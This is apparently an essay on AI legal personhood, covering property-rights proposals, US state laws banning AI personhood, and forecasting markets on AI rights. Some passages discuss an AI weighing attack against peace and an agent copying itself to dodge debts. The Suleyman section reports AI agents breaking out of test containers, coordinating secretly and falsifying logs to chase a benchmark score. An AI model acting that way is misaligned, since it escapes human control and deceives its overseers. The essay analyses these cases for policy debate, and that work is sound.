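The AI needs legal rights to make these gains. If it designs a drug for a company and the company refuses to pay, it must be able to enforce the contract. It must also be able to own the payment and sue anyone who steals or damages its property. An AI with these rights would pass Stone's test for its own losses, which no machine in this history has done. In a commentary published by LawAI, a research institute, Salib and Goldstein point out that companies and nation-states already have such rights.

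Even in this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting, so each side has to believe that the other will keep the peace. Nation-states are a slightly worrying comparison, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

The strongest objection is that the AI might get rich very quickly. A program that runs around the clock in thousands of copies could own a large part of the economy, and its payoff from attacking would rise with its power. If that payoff rose from 5 to 9, it would exceed the 8 that peace is worth. The AI might also stop needing what humans sell. If its gain from trade fell to 0.1 a year, peace would be worth only 3 + 1 = 4, and the AI would do better to attack even at the original payoff of 5.

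The proposal therefore seems most useful for AI systems that are strong enough to bargain but still need humans, and it may make later systems more dangerous. A legislature could tax or cap what AI systems own, but that would give them less reason to avoid conflict. LoPucki adds that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections. An AI that controlled a wealthy company could spend its money campaigning against the cap.

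### Which copy owes the money?

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind also leave consciousness aside. They describe personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", where "addressable" means that people can identify the AI and hold it to account. The obligations can be owed by the AI or to it. An ownerless agent needs to have obligations to others, as a ship does, while people need to have obligations to a "generative elder", an AI that matters because of its relationships with them, as they do to the Whanganui River.

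This flexibility is attractive, but the comparison with ships has a serious weakness, because a court officer can chain a ship to the dock, while a program can copy itself to another country before the officer arrives. A trading agent might owe a supplier $1 million and have only $200,000. Before the supplier wins in court, the agent could make ten copies of itself and pay each $20,000 for "consulting". If the law treats each copy as a separate person, the agent escapes its debt. If it treats them all as one person, a copy that somebody else was already running could have to pay for a fraud it had no part in.

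*How to Count AIs* (2026) divides this problem in two. "Thin" identity connects what an AI does to a human who is responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts millions of AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deal with each one directly. The article proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, as a solution to both. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

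In the example, the supplier would sue the A-corp that signed the contract, regardless of which copies were running it at the time. Courts can already reverse many payments that a company makes to cheat its creditors, and could presumably do the same for an A-corp. Companies are also much easier to count than minds. But the A-corp fits awkwardly with Salib and Goldstein's argument, because if the profits belong to human owners, the AI has less to lose by fighting.

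Another solution for an ownerless AI is to give it an owner. Property law often lets someone new claim abandoned property that nobody can trace to its old owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that such rules are harder to apply to AI systems that replicate and earn money for themselves. Someone who found and claimed the first copy of a program would not gain control over the other copies.

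### The Law Commission and the liability shield

In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published *AI and the Law*, a short discussion paper with a section on whether AI should have separate legal personality. The commission was concerned that an AI system might cause harm for which "no natural or legal person is liable". The European Parliament had a similar concern in 2017.

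The Law Commission called legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. The commission was not sure that any existing system was advanced enough, but it thought the option was "likely increasingly to be considered" if progress was fast. It wanted to ask whether the discussion should start now, in case highly advanced AI arrives "in the near future" (quoted in Legal Cheek, 2025). This is a cautious forecast about what lawyers and officials will consider, and the commission did not recommend granting AI legal personality.

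As with electronic personhood, the main danger is that developers would escape liability. Suppose a developer puts a delivery-drone program into a separate LLC with $50,000, and a drone injures someone who needs $400,000 in compensation. Bayern notes that an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own carelessness. If the developer was careless, the victim can therefore sue the developer for the full amount.

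Bayern then suggests that future statutes might encourage developers to set up companies for their programs by making the company, instead of the developer, responsible for harm by an electronic agent. Under that rule, the victim could be left with only $50,000. The EU's expert group had warned about this kind of shortage of assets. Strict liability for whoever uses the AI system would more directly close the gap that the Law Commission identified. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), which opposes AI personhood, likewise recommends treating AI as a tool that humans administer.

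### Harari at Davos

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos that every leader would soon have to answer the question "Will your country recognize the AI immigrants as legal persons?" By immigrants he meant millions of AI systems that cross borders without visas. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AIs are "obviously not persons", because they have no body or mind, but that legal persons are different.

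Harari observed that humans make the decisions when a company or a Hindu god goes to court. He predicted that AI systems will "soon" be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and operate a corporation without human executives, shareholders or trustees. He asked what other countries would do if the United States gave legal personhood to millions of AIs, which then started new corporations and invented financial products that no human could understand. He said that in ten years it will be too late to decide whether AIs should function as persons in markets, courts and churches, because "somebody else will already have decided it for you".

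Bayern's mechanism is plausible within the United States, where only one state needs to accept his companies. It is weaker between countries, because a country can refuse to let a foreign company trade. So far, four state legislatures have instead ruled out AI personhood.

Harari's main example is social media, where he said bots have operated as "functional persons" for at least a decade. None of those bots had legal rights. Similarly, AI systems could run most of the world's trading accounts by 2036 while the law still treated them all as property. Harari and someone who had predicted that no AI would become a legal person could then both say they had been right.

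### Forecasts and proposals

| Statement | Kind | What would count | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern: courts are unlikely to reject companies run by software | Forecast | A US court knowingly upholds a company whose program no human can overrule | Open |
| LoPucki: algorithmic entities are inevitable | Forecast without a date | One operates without human control | Open, and can never be proved wrong |
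| LoPucki: disclosure of company owners is not viable | Forecast | Congress does not require it | Wrong in 2021, though the Treasury exempted US companies in 2025 |
| Salib and Goldstein: private rights would make conflict less likely | Proposal with a conditional forecast | A country grants the rights, and its relations with AI systems are more peaceful than elsewhere | Void until a country does so |
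| Leibo and colleagues: tailor the bundle to each kind of AI | Proposal | A legislature or court gives an AI agent its own duties and a way to meet them | Not adopted |
| Law Commission: AI personality will increasingly be considered | Conditional forecast | More official reviews each year, if AI advances quickly | Open, with no threshold |
| Harari: AIs will soon be able to run a corporation alone | Forecast | A company trades for a year without a human decision | Open, since "soon" has no date |
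| Harari: too late to decide in ten years | Forecast | In January 2036, governments can no longer refuse or withdraw the status | Not yet due |

Bayern's forecast is unusual because someone could deliberately bring a court case to settle it. A founder could set up the kind of company Bayern describes, withdraw from it, and have it sue a customer over an unpaid bill. The customer would have a good reason to argue that the company no longer existed, and a judge would have to decide whether it did.

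## US state laws that deny AI personhood, 2022–2026

Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Four became law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). The Idaho and Utah laws forbid giving AI systems legal personhood, while the other two only define "person" in the state's statutes to exclude AI. In the first three laws, AI appears in a list that also includes animals and the natural environment.

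### Idaho's two bill numbers

Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of Idaho's House, introduced House Bill 647 in February 2022. It would have denied personhood to "environmental elements", AI, animals and inanimate objects. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a legal history of the Idaho and Utah laws, points out that the bill, read literally, cast doubt on the personhood of people and companies in Idaho, because humans are animals and a company is arguably an inanimate object.

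Nichols returned to the committee on 1 March with a substitute, House Bill 720, which became law. She had added the word "nonhuman" before "animals" and a sentence protecting companies, towns and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 2022. BillTrack50's *ID H0647* lists the original bill, HB 647, as dead on 31 March 2022, the day the governor signed HB 720.

The act provides that "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The House passed it by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and it took effect on 1 July. AI Frontiers dates the enactment to late 2022, several months too late. The act was the first ban on AI personhood, and it was already in force when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so it can't have been a reaction to chatbots.

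The Idaho bill was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature and animals. Nichols told senators that the farm industry had brought the issue to her and warned that groups were using personhood to stop people from using natural resources. When a colleague asked whether this had caused problems in Idaho, she said it had not and called her bill "proactive". Her main example involving machines was a planned robot brothel in Texas whose owners, she said, were about to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman counts this among several misleading stories that made the bill seem urgent. One senator who did address machines said that tractors and cars "don't count".

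### Utah's list of eleven

Walt Brooks, a Republican in Utah's House, introduced House Bill 249 in January 2024. Under it, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, starting with AI and including land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The House passed the bill 58 to 11 on 30 January, the Senate passed it 19 to 6 on 15 February, and the governor signed it on 20 March. In committee, Brooks gave the examples of a river in Brazil, an elephant in New York and dairy cows.

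Utah's law is better drafted than Idaho's. It names courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature as governmental entities, and it covers the rights and duties of companies as well as human beings, so it clearly leaves no room for AI systems as juridical persons. It also forbids governmental entities to "recognize" AI personhood, while Idaho's provides only that personhood shall not be "granted". If Nevada made an AI system a legal person and the system sued in Utah, a Utah judge would have to refuse to treat it as one.

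Including the legislature in Utah's ban on AI personhood changes very little, because legislatures can normally repeal their own statutes. If Utah's legislators wanted to grant AI personhood, they could repeal the ban in the same bill.

### North Dakota and Tennessee define a word

North Dakota's House Bill 1361 was originally the broadest of these bills. Its Republican sponsor, Cole Christensen, wanted to deny personhood "or any right personhood entails" to corporations and government bodies as well as to AI, animals and the environment. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company from suing over an unpaid invoice. The legislature replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for the state's code, which excludes AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. The bill became law in April 2023.

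Tennessee's law went through a similar change. Senator Mark Pody filed Senate Bill 837 in February 2025, with Michele Reneau as the House sponsor. The bill originally defined "life" and "natural person", and defined "human being" to include the unborn from fertilisation. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced these definitions with one clause on 6 April 2026. The Tennessee Code's definition of "person" now excludes AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837* (2026) gives the votes as 26 to 6 in the Senate that day and 93 to 2 in the House on 8 April. The law firm Orrick dates the law from 23 April, though its tracker still describes the original definitions. Reporters had also mistakenly described superseded text when covering Delvaux's draft in the European Parliament.

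There are either four bans or two, depending on the resolution criterion. AI Frontiers counts all four laws. Liebman excludes North Dakota because its law does not forbid anyone to grant personhood, and the same reasoning would exclude Tennessee.

The votes also suggest that the AI provisions are more popular than the rest of these bills. In Idaho and Utah, where most of the debate was about nature and animals, Liebman found that members split largely along party lines. Tennessee's bill dealt only with machines, and the House voted 93 to 2 for it. Republicans hold about three-quarters of the seats there, so most Democrats must have supported the bill.

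### Ohio's House Bill 469, clause by clause

Thaddeus Claggett, who chairs the technology committee in Ohio's House, introduced House Bill 469 on 23 September 2025. It goes much further than the four laws. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, sets out what it would do:

- Non-sentience. AI systems are nonsentient for all legal purposes. Nobody may recognise one as a legal person or consider it conscious or self-aware.
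- Marriage. An AI system cannot be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or of another AI system.
- Company office. An AI system cannot be an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to appoint one is void.
- Property. An AI system cannot own, control or hold title to anything. Its assets belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
- Liability. An AI system cannot be liable. The user or owner answers for any harm it causes, even if somebody misused it.

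Only the clause on company office bears on Bayern's scheme for a company with no members. The company owns the vending machines in that scheme, so the property clause would not apply, but a court could easily decide that a program that makes every decision is a manager. None of the four enacted laws deals with this. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems run.

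Claggett's bill is most detailed on liability. Developers and manufacturers are liable for defects in design, construction or instructions. A parent company is liable if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to escape damages, used its corporate structure to obscure who was liable, or controlled the risky decisions while using other companies to avoid liability. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" doesn't reduce anybody's liability. Owners or developers must report serious accidents.

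In the earlier drone example, a developer put a delivery-drone program into a company with only $50,000, and the injured victim needed $400,000. Under Claggett's bill, the victim could recover the rest from the developer by proving that the developer had deliberately underfunded the company. The clause on AI personhood would not help, because the liability shield is an ordinary company and the drone program has no legal status. The liability rules could work without the declaration that AI systems are nonsentient, and they would help victims more than the declaration would.

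According to Strohacker, these laws make "the user or owner" responsible for harm, which leaves open who pays when a hospital owns the AI system and a visiting doctor uses it.

### The other bills, and nine states or twelve

Missouri's House Bill 1462, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, contains much of the same wording. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, it declares AI systems non-sentient and bars them from being persons or spouses. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would have declared AI systems not conscious, sentient or self-aware, and denied them marriage and every other right or responsibility. In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard's bill to deny AI personhood passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026.

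| Bill | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ohio HB 469 | Not enacted; lapses if it does not pass before the session closes at the end of the month |
| Missouri HB 1462 | Not enacted; unfinished bills lapse when each year's session ends in May |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | Failed |
| Oklahoma (Maynard) | Passed the House, but did not become law before the session ended in May |
| Bills in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Washington | Not enacted |
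| Kentucky proposal, September 2026 | Not enacted; the next regular session starts in January 2027 |

Published counts of the states involved differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* gives "at least nine", naming Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Oklahoma, Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. AI Frontiers gives twelve, using a looser criterion that includes every bill since 2022 that bans AI personhood, declares AI non-conscious, or contains "related provisions". The three additional states include Wisconsin and probably Pennsylvania, since *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) mentions a bill there.

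The count of twelve comes from *Denying Personhood to AI*, a report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, who summarised it in a blog post, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. The report is dated 25 May 2026 in the reference list of *Artificial Persons* (2026). Alexander and Caviola also wrote the AI Frontiers article, so the two counts of twelve are not independent.

### What the sponsors wanted

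Several sponsors gave religious reasons. Claggett relied on the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". Pody wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". Nichols wrote to the law professor Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms" (Kalantry 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*).

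These reasons matter for forecasting because better AI does not weaken them. Brooks told Kalantry he thought AI might eventually show humanlike features and would still not be a person. Kurzweil expected machines to win rights by convincing us they are conscious, but a legislator who thinks personhood comes from God can be impressed by a machine's conversation and still vote for the ban.

Companies are an obvious difficulty for the view that personhood comes from being created in God's image, because they are legal persons too. When an Idaho senator asked Nichols how she could accept corporate personhood and reject every other kind, she answered only that her bill would not affect companies. Kalantry thinks the sponsors treat human genetics as the test of personhood, which explains why the same states protect embryos but not why they accept corporate personhood. A better answer from the sponsors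 would have been that a company's rights serve the humans who own it and work for it, whereas an AI system that owned property might serve nobody.

The most practical reason for the bans was accountability. Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Claggett told National Public Radio that the human must be responsible before the court, and that this is "the only thing that matters" (Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). Kaste's report also quotes Florida's attorney general, who was investigating OpenAI over a man who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a mass shooting. His prosecutors had told him that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, they would be charging them with murder. Because ChatGPT is not a person, he was investigating the company. This is the outcome Claggett wants, and it did not require a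 ban.

Christensen feared that machines would govern. He told Bloomberg Law that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress, phase out the state legislatures" and take away the courts' authority (Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*). The same article describes the forum as a regular target of conspiracy theories. Nichols expressed a milder fear to Bloomberg Law, saying, "Once the monster becomes the master, it is very difficult to switch that back" (Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*).

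Child safety is the weakest reason for denying AI personhood. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. These deaths are a good reason to regulate chatbots, but changing the legal definition of a person would not stop teenagers from becoming attached to them. The release's point about AI candidates in elections supports the bill better, since denying AI personhood would exclude them under a law that reserves public office for persons.

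### Copied text and missing opponents

The bills fall into two groups. The Regulatory Review found Utah's list of eleven things denied personhood, with the same definitions, in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. Washington's sponsor introduced his bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights. The timing suggests that this bill, like Utah's, was mainly a response to legal rights for nature, with AI listed alongside weather and atmospheric gases. The second group, bills from Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, shares text that declares AI "non-sentient". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* describes near-verbatim copying and ample evidence of coordination across state lines.

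Copying bills is ordinary practice in state legislatures and has no bearing on whether a bill is good, but it affects how much weight to give the number of states that pass one. Twelve states' laws would be strong evidence of what a thirteenth would decide if each state had studied AI personhood and decided against it. They are weaker evidence if a few sponsors passed around the same documents, though another copy in another state is then quite likely.

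The post also reports "virtually no organized opposition" and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. However, six Utah residents spoke against Brooks's bill in its first committee, including a campaigner for the Great Salt Lake. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases for animals, challenged Utah's law as a violation of the separation of powers, among other grounds. The trial court dismissed the case that May as one it could not decide, without ruling on the substance. Most of the visible opposition thus came from people concerned about lakes and animals. One exception is the United Foundation for AI Rights, which has compared the bans to laws that denied women the vote (Brakel 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*).

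### What a judge may still do

No AI system had legal rights, so the bans took none away. As AI Frontiers explains, the bans mainly affect judges, who can sometimes develop US law without a statute.

Suppose a competitor deletes the records of a small archive run by an AI system in Salt Lake City, and a lawyer asks a Utah court to recognise the system as a person so that it can sue. Before 2024, the judge would almost certainly have refused, but could have listened to experts and explained why. State law now requires the judge to refuse, whatever the experts say. Tennessee's statute only defines "person" for the state's code, so a judge there would not strictly have to dismiss a claim based on judge-made law or the state constitution, though most would follow the statute anyway.

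None of the four statutes affects a claim under the US Constitution, such as Solum's imagined lawsuit against slavery.

How much these bans matter depends on what judges would have done without them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personhood. Nearly every judge in Thaler's cases ruled against him on a much smaller question. If there was a 1% chance that a Utah judge would recognise an AI system as a legal person within ten years, the state's ban lowered that chance by one percentage point. The effect would be larger if AI systems came to own businesses in practice and judges were looking for somebody to hold liable.

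The laws are also unclear about partial rights. If Utah's legislature let AI systems hold bank accounts but gave them no other rights, this would conflict with the state's ban on AI personhood under the Orthodox View, which holds that a single right is enough to make something a legal person, but not under Kurki's bundle view. Utah's definition refers to "the legal rights and obligations" of a person, which could mean all of them or any of them. A court would probably give effect to the newer, more specific law, but a bank's lawyers might not want to risk testing this in court.

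Protections that don't require personhood are safer. One Utah legislator supported the state's ban on AI personhood partly because Utah already protects animals from cruelty without making them persons and could protect AI systems the same way.

### Sensible precaution or premature?

Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, shares the worry that AI personhood would let companies escape liability. He also argues that AI systems differ from rivers and companies because anyone can copy them. Millions of near-identical copies with the right to vote could overwhelm an election, and systems with a right to free speech could sue to overturn even a requirement to label AI-generated content.

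The argument about copies is a strong argument against giving AI systems votes. It is a weaker argument for the bans, which also rule out a legal status whose only right is to hold money for paying victims. AI Frontiers suggests narrower laws, such as bans on AI voting or access to the stock market. Brakel replies in effect that groups such as the United Foundation for AI Rights are not asking for such a limited status. That is true of those groups, but Salib and Goldstein want only private rights, such as property and contract, to make humans safer.

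Supporters of the bans come from several political directions. Terjesen and Ryall write that "philosophy, law, and common sense all demand" the line the states have drawn. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, objects that the rich already use corporate personhood to collect privileges and escape accountability. Supporters can now also cite a proposal from the other side as a reason for the bans. Brakel reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined an idea for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026.

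Alexander and Caviola, writing in AI Frontiers, call the bans premature. They don't think today's large language models should be legal persons, and they accept that personhood could help a rogue AI system build up wealth. But they argue that nobody knows whether legal status would make advanced AI agents easier or harder to control. An agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that could take these away might deter it from breaking the law, whether or not it feels anything. Brakel doubts that a fine would work on a machine as it does on a person.

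Researchers could investigate this disagreement by giving AI agents budgets in a simulated market, fining them for breaking rules, and seeing whether they then broke fewer rules. If they did, that would not prove that the same agents would behave outside the simulation, but it would be better evidence than either side has now. The bans do not prevent such experiments, but they do prevent a state from trying AI personhood on a small scale, which Alexander and Caviola would like to see.

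They also worry that the bans will be hard to undo. This is easy to overstate, since any of the four legislatures could repeal its law by an ordinary vote. But someone has to want the repeal enough to push for it, and AI systems don't vote or donate to campaigns.

An article in The Regulatory Review recommends a sunset clause that would end a ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Legislators who want human accountability would lose little, because they could renew the ban if their reasons still held, but those with religious grounds for it would see no point in the clause because they do not expect the answer on AI personhood to change. The article also compares the bills to a 1996 restriction on federal gun research, after which funding fell by 96%, although the law had banned only advocacy. The comparison is weak, as the article partly admits, because the personhood bills do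 not concern research funding.

The declarations that AI systems are not conscious seem much harder to defend than the bans on personhood. Legislators are entitled to decide who has personhood because it is a legal status, but they can't settle by vote whether a machine has experiences, which is a question of fact on which specialists disagree. The Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills contain such a declaration, but none of the four enacted laws does. Tennessee's legislators removed the closest thing to one, their definition of "life", before they voted.

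### Liability without personhood

Forrest, the former judge, told Kaste that there is "a hole in the law" when an AI agent acts without its user's permission. Some of her colleagues would address this with a limited form of personhood. Solum said in the same report that the law could recognise AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" tomorrow if somebody wanted it to, although he would not hold today's models criminally liable.

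Legislators have other ways to assign liability for harm involving AI. Kalantry describes a California law under which a defendant cannot escape a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The draft had one Republican backer and was not law.

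In a hypothetical case, a travel agency in Ohio tells an AI agent to find cheap flights, and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system. Under Claggett's bill, the travel agency would be responsible as the user, and the airline could recover from the developer only by proving a defect. Under the federal draft, the developer would be liable. The developer seems the better party to hold liable, because it can retrain the model for every customer at once, while the travel agency can do little except stop using it. The case would be different if the user had switched off the safeguards.

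Neither rule requires deciding whether the agent is a person or has a mind. Claggett hopes that enough state bans will persuade Congress to pass a national one, but a federal rule on developers' liability would address his concern about accountability more directly.

### Did anyone see the bans coming?

Nobody appears to have predicted before 2022 that legislatures would ban AI personhood when none had yet granted it. Putnam came close when he expected conservative opposition to robots that claimed to be alive, and so did Hanson when he expected lawmakers to hold back the emotional development of machines. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed stating in law that AI systems have no legal personality, but it was not predicting what other legislatures would do.

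Academic writers discussed denying AI personhood mostly as a moral question. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who thought that denying personhood to autonomous agents would be "chauvinistic" at best, and Solum, who thought it echoed slave owners' arguments. They imagined humans rejecting a machine that already had a good claim to personhood. *Human Indignity* (2018) examined how AI personhood would affect human dignity and safety, and noted that loopholes in company law might make new legislation unnecessary. It did not focus on how states would respond, though legislators could have read it as a reason to act early.

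Most forecasters assumed that machines would improve, somebody would claim rights for them, and the law would then respond. Idaho's legislators acted before such a claim arose, during an argument about farm animals and rivers. Florida had barred its local governments from recognising rights for nature in 2020, so a forecaster in 2021 might have expected similar laws elsewhere, but would have needed some luck to guess that one of them would mention AI.

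Banning AI personhood is also easier than granting AI systems rights. A ban needs only one sentence, and no existing company or voter loses anything by it. To grant property rights, a legislature has to settle who sues on an AI system's behalf, which copy owns what, and who pays when the money runs out.

John Ehrett, an opponent of AI personhood, argued in April 2026 for the Institute for Family Studies that current social and legal trends suggest "the eventual political recognition of some form of personhood status for AI systems". He gave no date, so the forecast cannot be proven wrong, but Tennessee's governor signed a law denying AI personhood that same month.

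## Probability forecasts and surveys, 2016–2026

Hardly any of the predictions described so far came with a probability. Users of forecasting platforms do give probabilities, and a few did so a month before the European Parliament voted on robots. Others have since estimated probabilities for AI property rights, court rulings and laws against cruelty to AI. Researchers have also asked experts and the public what they expect and what they would support.

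### Twenty-six forecasters and the European Parliament

The Metaculus question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* opened on 13 January 2017, the day after the Parliament's legal affairs committee approved Delvaux's report, and closed on 1 February. The 26 participants gave a median forecast of 25%. The Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February, and Metaculus resolved the question as "yes" a week later.

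But the Parliament had not granted personhood to anything. Its resolution was non-legislative and only raised the possibility (Zevenbergen, 2018). The headline can therefore be read in two ways. The loose reading, which fits the official result, only required the Parliament to adopt a text that mentioned AI personhood. The strict reading required it to pass a rule that made some AI system a person. The table gives Brier scores for several forecasts on each reading.

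| Forecast | Loose reading (yes) | Strict reading (no) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 25% (the community) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The community forecast scored much worse than a 50% forecast under the official resolution, but much better than one under the strict reading. The 5% forecast is either the best or the worst in the table, depending on what "granting" means.

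Metaculus also scores forecasts on a scale where a constant 50% scores zero, and the community forecast scored −142.4. The community forecast still did better than its members did on average, with a peer score of 16.5.

A forecast of 25% is odd whether the question required an actual grant of personhood or only a resolution. The committee had just approved the report by a wide margin, so the full Parliament was likely to adopt something similar. But Parliament had no power to grant personhood, so the chance of an actual grant was close to zero. Some of the 26 forecasters may have doubted that Parliament would vote for anything so strange. Others were probably predicting how Metaculus would read the question, and a score for the forecast mostly measures skill at that. For example, someone who gave the resolution a 90% chance of passing, and an actual grant no chance, would arrive at 25% by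 assuming a 28% chance that Metaculus would count the resolution, since 0.9 × 0.28 is about 0.25.

### Rights or protection from abuse before 2035

A later Metaculus question, *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, is about whether this will happen anywhere in the United States before 2035. In December 2024, 213 forecasters gave it a 22% chance, and the middle half of their forecasts were between 12% and 35%. By October 2025 the forecast had fallen to 15%.

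Part of this fall is expected because time passed without the event happening. If each month of the ten years carried the same risk, ten months without the event should have lowered the forecast from 22% to about 20%. The other five points need another explanation, such as new forecasters or the state bills against AI personhood.

The question covers two very different events, joined by "or". Giving an AI system legal rights would need a complicated law. But a town council could protect one from abuse just by making it an offence to kick delivery robots, and the robots would still fail Stone's test.

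The probability of a "yes" therefore has two parts:

P(yes) = P(clear case) + P(only a borderline case) × P(the platform accepts it)

As a hypothetical example, a forecaster might give a clear grant of rights a 3% chance and a borderline event a 24% chance, and think Metaculus would accept half of such borderline events. The forecast would then be 3% + 12% = 15%, the same as the community's in October 2025, even though this forecaster thinks real legal rights are very unlikely. The 15% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance of AI personhood.

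### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

A borderline case is the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The update, published on 8 October 2026 and in force since 12 November, includes a change "to address abusive behavior toward our models". The new rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*. It covers only extreme cases, so it does not apply to a user who swears at Claude over a broken spreadsheet.

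In the everyday sense, this protects an AI system from abuse in the United States. Legally, it is a condition of using a product, and Anthropic can delete it without asking a legislature. If a user torments Claude for hours, Anthropic can close the account, but no prosecutor will get involved, and the user can continue with a competitor's model or a downloaded one. If Anthropic sued for breach of the terms, it would be suing for its own loss and would keep any damages, like the master in Stone's first society.

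The rule should therefore not count as legal protection, though the word "legal" appears only before "rights" in the Metaculus headline. Manifold's question *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty* is clearer because its criteria require action by the federal government or a state. Traders there gave such protection a 73% chance of happening before 2050.

The rule also does not show that Anthropic thinks its models can suffer. The policy does not explicitly mention "model welfare", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). A company could adopt the same rule for Kant's reason, that cruelty to one thing makes people crueller to others. But Anthropic has a research programme on model welfare and has said it is unsure whether Claude has moral status.

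### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had attacked that uncertainty three weeks before Anthropic announced the rule. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, asserts that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that developers must not train them to act as if they did. His argument about Anthropic goes roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic trains Claude on a document, its constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.
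2. Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have an inner life.
3. A very capable system that thinks it may have rights will act as if it is entitled to them, and humans may be unable to control it.

The second step is right that a model's statement that it may be conscious tells us very little if its developer trained it to say so. The same is true of a model trained to deny being conscious, though Suleyman does not dwell on this. His confidence comes from the view that consciousness is probably biological. He admits that the science is not settled, so his evidence does not support a claim as strong as "AIs are not conscious."

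The third step contradicts Salib and Goldstein, who expect private rights to make conflict less likely. Neither side has tested its claim on systems powerful enough to matter. Suleyman's main example is an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents broke out of their test containers, coordinated over a message board they had built, and falsified their logs. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed humans were imprisoning them unfairly, which might well have been worse. But the agents broke out while only trying to get a high score on a benchmark, so keeping quiet about rights is not enough to keep agents under control.

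The objection also fits the constitution better than the cruelty rule, which binds users and need not be part of training. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked whether Microsoft would take a similar approach, Suleyman answered, "No. Not while I'm around." His reason again concerned what developers tell models in training.

His answer fairly summarizes the difference between company policy and law. Two large companies have opposite policies on the same subject, and either could change its policy under a new chief, while a statute usually stays in force after the people who passed it leave office.

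### Play money on property and personhood

Users of the prediction market Manifold bet with mana (Ṁ), a play currency they can't turn into cash. A share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, so a price of Ṁ0.38 corresponds to a probability of 38%. Several Manifold markets are about legal rights for AI.

| Event | Price or date | Traders and volume | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law recognises AI property rights before 2040 | 38% | 5 traders, Ṁ431 | December 2025 |
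| Some AIs may own property in the US before 2050 | 29% | 23 traders, Ṁ853 | December 2024 |
| The same | 30% | 25 traders, Ṁ1,495 | September 2025 |
| A US court first rules that an AI is legally a person | 2053 | 15 traders, Ṁ423 | April 2025 |
| Some AIs get legal protection from cruelty in the US before 2050 | 73% | 21 traders, Ṁ788 | May 2025 |

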